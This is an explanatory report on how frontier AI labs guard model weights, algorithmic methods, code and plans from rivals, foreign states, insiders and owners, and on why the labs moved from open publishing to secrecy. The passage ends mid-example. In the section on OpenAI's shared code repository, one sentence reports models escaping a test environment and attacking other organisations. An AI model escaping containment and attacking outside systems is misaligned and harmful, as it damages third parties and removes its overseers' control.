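# How frontier AI labs guard their secrets from rivals, insiders and parent companies

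## What AI labs try to keep secret, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. This work is very expensive and produces information that others want: the finished model, the methods used to make it, the researchers' code and notes, and the company's plans. Labs protect this information much as banks and defence contractors protect theirs, with locked rooms, limits on who may read what, and checks on staff. They guard it from a more unusual range of people, including foreign intelligence services, their own employees and, in some cases, the companies that own or finance them.

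### The labs and their owners

Six labs come up most often.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, with a holding worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft is a major shareholder. The Japanese group SoftBank holds about 13%, as the Chinese business-news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a further $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.
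- Anthropic makes Claude and listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%, and cited estimates for Amazon in the mid-to-high teens.
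- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Alphabet, Google's holding company, owns all of it.
- Meta, the listed company behind Facebook and Instagram, runs its lab as a division and pays for it out of its own business.
- xAI, Elon Musk's lab and the maker of Grok, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which filed to go public in May 2026.
- Safe Superintelligence is a small company that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. Its early money came from venture-capital firms, among them Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital.

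Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each committed money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet owns one lab outright and about a seventh of a competitor. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets such stakes as hedges on the technology companies' own AI projects and notes that they stop short of control. Even without control, a shareholder with money in two rivals has reason to want information about both, and a lab that briefs such a shareholder has to consider who else might learn what it shared.

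### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, which is why RAND, an American research organisation, described them in 2024 as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which is a lot of data to move out of a company unnoticed. The lab can also keep its copies on a small number of well-guarded servers. A thief who succeeds anyway has a working model at once and can retrain it for other purposes, but doesn't get the lab's next model, and the stolen one loses value when that comes out.

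An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that makes training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on model weights, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others can be described in a sentence. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

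A stolen method is useful in a different way from stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. To do so, they would have needed their own computing power, data and engineers. A thief without those can at best sell the idea to someone better equipped.

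Theft of this kind is also hard to notice, because the lab still has the original. Competitors often reach the same idea independently, so a lab that recognises its own technique in a rival's model may never find out how the rival got it. Outsiders can work out some secrets once the product launches, by observing how the model behaves.

Code and research notes are far smaller than a set of weights. They fit on a memory stick or in a private cloud account, and researchers need them on their laptops every day. Stealing them saves a rival engineering work, and a record of failed experiments saves it from repeating them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard code and documents as forms that a method takes, and the RAND framework does not treat them as a separate kind of secret. One training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memory, each open to a different sort of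 theft. Treating code and documents separately is still useful to a company deciding what to protect first, because copying a file, unlike remembering a conversation, can leave a record on its systems.

Unlike technical secrets, a lab's plans would not help anyone train a model. They include product dates, deals under negotiation and talks about who should govern the lab. A rival that knows a launch date can announce something the day before, and a negotiator who knows the other side's fallback position can hold out for more, but most plans lose their value within months. Plans are also kept in different places from technical secrets, mainly executives' inboxes, calendars and meeting rooms. A lab may most want to hide them from its owner, as when DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google over the lab's independence.

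### Who might take them

Rival companies have the most obvious use for a lab's methods, and they can get them without a break-in by hiring the people who know them. They can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI reportedly sped up a tightening of its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was allegedly distilled from ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI itself faces accusations in a lawsuit by Apple. Fortune's July 2026 summary of the claims lists stolen laptops, secret moles and recruiting as a form of espionage.

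Foreign states have the most resources. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into a single operation. The lowest class is one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. A leading state's standard operation is equivalent to about 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. For the highest class, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that a major power puts 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion into an operation against one of the few targets it cares about most.

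It is harder to establish how much of that effort states direct at AI labs. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation that drew partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans. The investigation found that state espionage now targets the biggest technology companies and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from American intelligence. Anthropic's filing to investors is firmer evidence, because a company is legally accountable for what it tells investors. In the filing, Anthropic stated that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

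An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's premises, systems or information, including contractors. Insiders need few resources because they already have access. RAND puts them in its middle class of attackers, alongside criminal syndicates with ten professionals and $1 million, because it judges that defending against either takes a similar investment. Some insiders act alone, for money, out of a grievance, or to take something to their next job. Others act under pressure. A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service may talk an employee into a small favour, reveal that it was a crime, and then threaten exposure unless the employee keeps helping. Many more insiders reveal secrets by talking too freely at conferences.

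Prosecutors have brought a few such cases. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) covers one against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) mentions another, in which a court sent a former Google engineer to prison for stealing AI trade secrets. Part of that conviction has since been thrown out.

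Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of taking an algorithmic secret. They added six that RAND's earlier work on weights had not included, and five of those six turn on what people say, show or remember:

- former employees who carry knowledge with them
- conversations designed to draw information out
- listening or filming from outside a building
- hidden devices inside it
- a glance over someone's shoulder

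The 20 experts behind the study ranked human spying as the most serious threat. They gave their judgements in and around a workshop in May 2025, so the ranking reflects professional opinion rather than a count of thefts, though it does fit the nature of the secret.

Suppliers can gain access to a lab's information by hosting its computing, writing software it depends on, or maintaining its buildings. Some suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing, and SpaceX trains language models that compete with Claude. To protect what it runs on those machines, Anthropic has to rely on its own technical safeguards and on the contract, which presumably restricts what SpaceX may look at.

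A lab's parent company or main investor may have a legal right to see its secrets, in which case it doesn't need to steal them. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. The two companies amended their agreement in April 2026. The terms listed in Microsoft (2026) keep Microsoft's licence to models and products through 2032 but make it non-exclusive. They do not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether the earlier right stands unchanged.

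An investor without such a right can still try to get access. RAND's list of attacks includes investments or grants that look innocent at first but are later used as leverage to force access.

### Two meanings of insider surveillance

"Insider surveillance" can mean spying on a lab by someone inside it, such as an employee who hides a microphone in a meeting room or photographs a whiteboard. It can also mean the lab, or its parent company, watching its own staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "internal surveillance" for hidden recording devices inside a building and "insider-risk surveillance" for an employer's monitoring of its people.

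Fear of spying is the usual justification for monitoring staff. RAND sets out five levels of protection and recommends measures for each. The third level, meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, includes software that flags unusual behaviour on company systems. The fourth adds broader surveillance of staff, restrictions on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor employees.

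The people who monitor a lab's staff need wide access themselves, which makes them valuable targets for spies. The logs they collect may be used to identify people who copied files for a journalist or regulator, as well as those who did so for a competitor. If a parent company runs the lab's email and document storage, it has the technical means to watch the lab, even if the lab's managers don't want it to.

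### Why the law rewards visible protection

American law gives companies a further reason to guard information and to show that they do. The US Code defines trade secrets as covering "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", so weights, methods, code and plans can all qualify if they meet two conditions. The information must have economic value because it is not generally known and others cannot readily work it out by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

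To meet the second condition, a lab that sues a former employee needs evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In a trial in California, where several of the labs have their headquarters, jurors may hear this condition in the wording of the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western states. Signed confidentiality agreements, documents marked as restricted, access lists and badge-controlled doors are better evidence than an unwritten understanding among colleagues. A lab therefore has reason to adopt measures it can document, even if their practical effect is modest, because without them it may lose its legal claim along with the information. Since the measures need only be reasonable, a company can meet the test and still lose its secrets to a skilled spy.

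The law offers little or no protection against some of the adversaries above. A lawsuit comes after the loss and does little against a foreign intelligence service. The law gives no remedy against a competitor that found the same method through its own research. It also doesn't help a wholly owned lab against its parent, because the parent can claim to be the secrets' legal owner.

Too few thefts are public to tell who steals most often, so the pairings below match each kind of secret with those who could most easily get it and use it.

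| Kind of secret | Likeliest taker | Measure meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A foreign state with its own computing hardware | Egress control: limits on what data may leave the network, where to and how fast |
| Algorithmic secrets | A rival that hires or questions a researcher | Compartmentalisation: each person sees only what their work requires |
| Code and research notes | An insider, alone or under pressure | Access controls and monitoring of copying |
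| Plans | A parent company or main investor | Meetings in person, and records kept off shared systems |

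## Why rivalry made open research labs secretive

When OpenAI's founders announced their lab in 2015, they promised to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. Vincent recalled the promise in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical detail. Google's researchers had also published freely until about then. The shift to secrecy took roughly eight years and began with a rivalry between two labs, before one of them had been founded.

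### A safety meeting and a new competitor

In August 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, the lab's safety board met at Elon Musk's SpaceX. The board's job was to consider the risks of DeepMind's work. According to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, Musk used what he learned at the meeting to found OpenAI. If so, neither locks nor a search for hidden microphones, a precaution Sam Altman of OpenAI took years later, would have protected DeepMind, because Musk was there by invitation.

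Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman proposed a competitor to Google about three months before the safety board met. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that AI was probably unstoppable and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a starting team of seven to ten people and a governing group of five, and Musk replied "Agree on all". The board meeting may have shown Musk how far DeepMind had got, but it can't have given him the idea for a competitor. Musk's own explanation is a falling-out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says did not take AI safety seriously.

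OpenAI and DeepMind first competed over people. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts. OpenAI's standard offer at the time was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one candidate it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. A lab that could not match such pay had to offer something else, and the freedom to publish mattered a lot to scientists who build their careers on papers.

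### Less open as AI gets closer

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders a message from a correspondent who thought that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, answered on 2 January 2016. He argued that if AI at some point improves very quickly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

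OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in a public answer to Musk's lawsuit to show that he had agreed. The main text of the answer ends the quotation after "science". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* prints the rest of the sentence, which says that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment purposes. With that clause included, the email describes openness as a recruitment strategy to be given up later.

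Other founders had made similar reservations. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk in an email that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this. OpenAI (2024) reproduced the email in a second, longer reply to Musk. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker, writing that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. When Vincent asked in 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said "Flat out, we were wrong," although his own email shows that he had expected the change from the start.

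### Expensive hardware and foreign rivals

In 2016 OpenAI had no product and little worth stealing, but its need for computing power changed that. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to increase OpenAI's supply of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. He guessed that the hardware for human-level AI would cost less than $10 billion in total. Donations on that scale were unlikely, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return.

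The July email also argued that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. This helps to explain a saying reported from OpenAI in 2019, that its secret could be "written on a grain of rice". The secret was probably little more than the belief that known methods would keep improving if someone trained much larger models on much more data. An idea that short is very hard to protect. A competitor could learn it from an overheard phone call, the kind of leak RAND's experts worried about, and anyone convinced by it would need only money and engineers to act on it. Even so, Manheim judges in *How OpenAI* that the company was effectively alone in large language models through 2021.

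OpenAI's founders first raised the subject of foreign states in their correspondence on 21 July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to, at some unknown date, a government project. The two were discussing what sort of organisation OpenAI should be, and neither mentioned publishing less. By 2019 Altman was citing foreign adversaries as a reason for less openness.

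Secrecy inside the company grew at about the same time. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter's summary of a 2020 investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, contrasts the lab's early software, which anyone could use, with later projects that it kept secret. OpenAI required employees on those projects to sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to talk to the press.

### From published methods to withheld ones

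OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three months later Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told his staff at a meeting to hold back their papers until Google had turned the work into products. Dean had run the department much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a May 2023 Washington Post report, cites two people who knew of the meeting and said Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. One of those papers had introduced the transformer.

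When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In interviews that week, Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more capable of causing harm.

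DeepSeek's January 2025 model, allegedly distilled from ChatGPT, caused the next alarm. Withholding papers does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. The episode also led some people to doubt that the earlier secrecy had achieved much. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published that year, raises the question of whether the move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for OpenAI's business. OpenAI still responded with more internal restrictions, including the tenting rules that limited what colleagues could tell each other.

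In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, citing seven current and former research scientists (excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said.

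### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the fullest early attempt to work out whether such secrecy is good for the world. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as several separate choices. A lab can be open or closed about its goals, source code, science, data, safety techniques and systems' capabilities, and the best choice may differ for each.

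In the short term, Bostrom expects more openness to do mostly good, since more people can use what already exists. Openness could discourage companies from paying for research, because competitors can copy it. One reason they might still pay is that doing original research builds the skill to keep up with discoveries made elsewhere, which Bostrom calls "absorptive capacity", a term borrowed from economists.

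The longer-term worry is a race in which competitors accept more risk to be first. For example, a lab a year ahead of its nearest rival could use a safety method that delays it by six months and still finish first. If shared code and science had cut its lead to two months, using the method would mean losing. Bostrom concludes that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make such a choice between safety and winning more likely, while openness about safety measures and goals looks beneficial in both the short and long term.

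How much the race should matter depends partly on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain if AI's benefits arrive in their lifetimes, which is a reason to favour whatever speeds up research. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will care less about a delay and more about avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't settle the question.

Two of its assumptions have since become easier to check. One is that secrecy lengthens the leader's lead, which is false if rivals soon find the same method themselves. The other is that the leader would spend the extra time on safety. In the months when Google restricted its papers, it used the time to catch up with ChatGPT, trying to launch products faster and lowering the bar for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups.

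Secrecy also risks leaving powerful AI to a few people who tell nobody what they are doing. In *Clopen AI* (2016), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna separated technical openness (about research) from strategic openness (about who is building what and why). A lab can then keep its methods private and still tell others its plans. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) similarly argues that trust between developers and the public requires some openness but rarely full openness. Its suggestions include explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors to the lab and opening individual systems to detailed scrutiny.

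### Four explanations tested

The wish to protect a commercial lead fits the dates of the publication limits best. Dean introduced his rule three months after a competitor's success and gave as his reason that the competitor was reading Google's papers. DeepMind's six-month embargo covers generative AI, where Google's products compete with OpenAI's. Six months is a plausible length for protecting a commercial advantage but a strange one for a safety measure, since a method too dangerous to publish will usually still be dangerous six months later.

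Differences between companies also suggest a commercial motive for secrecy. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which may use advanced AI as a tool for other business goals. Meta could give models away and still earn money from its main business, while OpenAI would be giving away its product. But a commercial motive can't explain Sutskever's email of January 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell.

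**National security.** Musk brought up China in 2017 and Altman brought up foreign adversaries in 2019, so concern about national security is older than the major restrictions. But the companies hardly mentioned it when they explained why they were restricting publication. Dean was worried about a start-up in San Francisco, and the GPT-4 report mentions competition and safety without naming states. DeepSeek's model gave the national security argument a prominent public example, but by then Google and OpenAI had been holding back technical details for nearly two years. National security better explains why OpenAI later tightened controls on its own staff.

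Of the four explanations, **safety** is supported by the earliest documents, which were private, so the founders had less reason to try to look good in them. But the labs have not kept secret what a concern for safety would suggest. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2, citing misuse, while describing the method in a paper; it released the full model that November. With GPT-4 it did the reverse, selling access to the model and hiding the method. It also publicised the model's test results and gave demonstrations. By Bostrom's reasoning, advertising capabilities may itself intensify a race, but a company selling a model has to tell customers what the model can do.

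Hiding a method doesn't stop customers from misusing the model either. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites recent work which found that many harms stem less from openness than from availability and capability, and that widely available proprietary models also enable misuse at scale. Secrecy about methods could still slow the race. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post written after GPT-4's release, praises DeepMind for this reason. Its author credits the lab with avoiding hype and suspects it also leaves research unpublished. The author believes the race would kill everyone and expects such restraint to hurt DeepMind's own position. The later accounts from DeepMind's researchers don't support such a generous reading, because they describe a lab protecting Google's advantage.

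Secrecy can also spare a company's management embarrassment, lawsuits or argument. Three former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the lab was especially reluctant to publish papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others, although publishing a bad test result gives rivals no method to copy. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A wish to avoid a public quarrel may explain that better than a wish to protect a lead. In 2023, some Google staff feared that the new approval process could quietly suppress controversial work, such as a 2020 paper on the harms of language models by leaders of the company's ethics team.

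The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In notes from September 2017, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis wrote that Altman was annoyed by how fully Brockman and Sutskever kept the team informed about the founders' negotiations, which he felt distracted people. Copyright gave the company another reason to stay silent about its training data. When Vincent asked whether legal liability was a factor, Sutskever answered that training data was technology like the rest. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say for certain that the data contained no pirated material.

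Managers rarely write down that secrecy suits them, so the lack of such documents proves little. The evidence for this motive comes mainly from unnamed current and former staff, some of whom may have had papers turned down. This motive seems most likely to have added to the commercial one, because reviewers who can stop a paper for helping a competitor can also stop one that is awkward for the company.

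### What a secret method is worth

These motives grew stronger as models became more expensive. If a hypothetical lab spends $1 billion on each training run and finds a method that cuts the cost by 20%, the method is worth $200 million per run while rivals lack it. On a $1 million run, the same method would save $200,000, about one researcher's salary at OpenAI in early 2016. A lab at that stage could give the idea away and gain more in reputation than it lost.

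The lab keeps its own saving when rivals learn the method, but its advantage over them shrinks. Suppose that the advantage is proportional to the share of rivals who still lack the method, and that a fixed fraction *r* of those rivals discover it between one run and the next. The advantage on run *n* is then $200 million × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1), which adds up to $200 million ÷ *r* over all future runs.

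| Training run | Half of remaining rivals find it between runs | A quarter of remaining rivals find it between runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | $200 million | $200 million |
| Second | $100 million | $150 million |
| Third | $50 million | $113 million |
| Fourth | $25 million | $84 million |
| All runs, without end | $400 million | $800 million |

A lab that publishes straight after its first run keeps $200 million of this, so further secrecy is worth another $200 million if rivals are quick to find the method and $600 million if they are slow. If the lab trains a new model every six months, an embargo as long as DeepMind's protects the second run too. The lab then keeps $300 million out of $400 million when rivals are quick, but only $350 million out of $800 million when they are slow. Short embargoes therefore suit methods that others are about to find anyway, while a lab with a surprising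 idea has a much stronger reason never to publish it.

RAND cites a rate of progress at which computing needs halve about every eight months. At that rate, a 20% saving equals about eleven weeks of ordinary progress across the field. That lead is useful for one product launch, but to stay ahead a lab needs a steady supply of such methods and therefore the people who find them.

Secrecy makes those people harder to recruit and keep. Many scientists joined Google on the promise that they could take part in the wider discussion in their field, and the Washington Post reported that some left over the new restrictions. Those who stayed risked seeing someone else publish their discovery first. Replacing them can cost more than the secrets are worth. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, and part of his start-up's team, and in June 2026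 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Whatever his reasons, Google had paid two and a half times the larger total in the table. Departures also spread the lab's secrets. If they raise the fraction of rivals who learn the method between runs from a quarter to a half, the method's total value falls from $800 million to $400 million.

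The loss of outside criticism is harder to measure. Sutskever accepted that if more people studied OpenAI's models, "we would learn more about them", and the company gave some academic institutions access. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI explained to Vincent that access alone was not enough, because users who didn't know what data GPT-4 had learned from could not tell where it was likely to fail. He compared it to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought OpenAI had every right to keep its business secrets but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong.

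The wider field loses too. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports one start-up chief executive's view that DeepMind's rules will stifle innovation. A large lab may see that as a benefit if the innovation would have come from a competitor. Brian Kihoon Lee, a former Google researcher, described the change as a shift from peacetime, when publishing helps the whole field grow, to wartime, when a company must also watch how fast its competitors' share is growing.

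## Deciding which employees may know what

A lab that stops publishing a method still has to use it, so some of its staff must know how it works. Compartmentalisation is the procedure for deciding which staff. To restrict the hypothetical method from earlier, which cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by 20%, a lab would have to do roughly six things.

1. Classify the work. Someone decides whether all staff may see it, or only people on a list. The label should cover the results as well as the method, because a chart of falling training costs would tell colleagues that something had changed.
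2. Name an owner, who answers for the list. Otherwise requests for access go to an IT department that can't judge them, or to whichever team member is most obliging.
3. Admit people by name. Each gives a reason, and the owner agrees or refuses. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends a stricter version for the systems that train and run advanced models, in which nobody has permanent access and staff ask a coworker for a limited period, with a business reason.
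4. Separate the code and documents, so that only people on the list can open them.
5. Set rules for talk. Members need to know where they may discuss the work and what to tell a colleague who asks about it.
6. Remove access when the project ends or a member moves to other work. People will remember what they learned, but they can no longer copy the files or read later results. This step is easy to forget, since few employees complain of having too much access.

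### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly calls its version "tenting". Only people the company has "read in" to a project, meaning formally cleared and briefed, may enter the tent. The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. Its main example was o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry.

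The tent around o1 covered code, data and conversation. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, and that others had to keep quiet or talk elsewhere. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting separated even senior staff from one another. Limits on conversation are harder to enforce than limits on code or data, because conversations in a corridor aren't logged.

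Some staff found the arrangement almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. A single boundary around a large project would have that effect. For example, an engineer who runs the software that assigns training jobs to chips would need to know how much memory the new model will use, but not how it learns to reason. The owner can let them into the whole project, which tells them too much, or keep them out and let them guess. OpenAI seems to have divided information more finely since then. According to SiliconANGLE, the same person said that over time more people were "read in on the things they need to be" without learning the rest.

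DeepSeek was probably not the original reason for tenting, because OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and finished o1 before DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. Tenting would also have done nothing against distillation. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces part of the newspaper's report, quotes a person close to the security team as saying that the episode made OpenAI "much more rigorous". OpenAI told the newspaper that it was not responding to any single incident, according to Design & Reuse.

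### The shared code repository

Sixteen months later, Reuters published a much less flattering account of access inside OpenAI. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, known as a monorepo, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on the workplace chat service Slack.

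Staff had complained about this for years, some of them since before ChatGPT came out. They took their concerns to top executives and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that three of the sources also said researchers' changes to the internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through a regular security review. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically.

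Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In a separate episode that fits his description, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with security concerns months before the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

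OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI said the monorepo does not hold all its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

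Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have guarded o1 closely while leaving a lot of other work in the shared repository, and some of what the five people described is in the past. But "much of" the most sensitive work is not all of it. A tent is also hard to maintain after a launch, because the engineers who build a new model into ChatGPT need information that only its developers had before. Neither the Financial Times' sources nor Reuters' explained what happened to the restrictions on o1 after it launched.

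The best sign that OpenAI's management came to share the concern is that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. That is a large sacrifice for a company that competes on speed, though the figure comes from one unnamed person. Staff found the recording device in the conference room only on 30 September, so it can't have prompted the reassignment. No one has shown that loose access to code or notes led to that incident or to any known theft.

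### Dividing by method at Anthropic

Anthropic calls some of its algorithmic secrets "compute multipliers", because a method that makes training more efficient is equivalent to having more computing power. In a 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that only people who need a particular multiplier know about it. Very few people could therefore leak all the secrets, he said, though a larger number could leak one. He compared the approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells.

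This scheme would simplify the case of the engineer who assigns training jobs, because Anthropic could tell them about the one multiplier that affects memory use and none of the others. It would also add administration, since a model that combines ten methods needs ten lists. The scheme works only for methods that staff can use separately. Somebody has to understand how all ten interact, and that person is as valuable to a spy as anyone at a lab with no compartments.

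Amodei had kept such lists before, on a very small scale. Around the time of the transformer paper, he wrote a document called "the big blob of compute", in which he argued that results depend mainly on model size, computing power, and the quantity and quality of the data. He showed it to a few people, and other documents to almost nobody. The idea closely resembles the one OpenAI's staff could supposedly write on a grain of rice. By 2023 he thought nobody would learn anything new from the document.

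There is less outside evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Amodei was describing his own company, which then had roughly 150 people and had introduced the measures only in the previous few months. He declined to go into detail, and no group of former staff has given a public account to compare with his.

Anthropic is more open with its staff about plans than about methods. Its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security and safety work, omits some passages to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Anthropic says on the roadmap's page that all full-time employees get the complete version. Many of the goals require people in different departments to coordinate, so they need to know what the goals are. This resembles Krakovna's distinction between technical and strategic openness, applied inside a company.

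### How the odds of a leak grow

In the same interview, Amodei said that if a company has 1,000 people who all know every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker". To see why, suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. Each person then has a 99.5% chance of keeping quiet, so the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it that year is 1 − 0.995^*n*. That is about 22% for 50 people and more than 99% for 1,000.

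The 0.5% is an illustration, since no lab has published a real rate. The assumption that employees' risks are independent is weaker, because a failed product, a round of layoffs or a popular leader's departure can make many people resentful, or ready to move to a rival, in the same month. Suppose instead that nine years in ten are calm, with a 0.1% risk per person, and the tenth is bad, with a 4.1% risk. The average is still 0.5%, but the results change.

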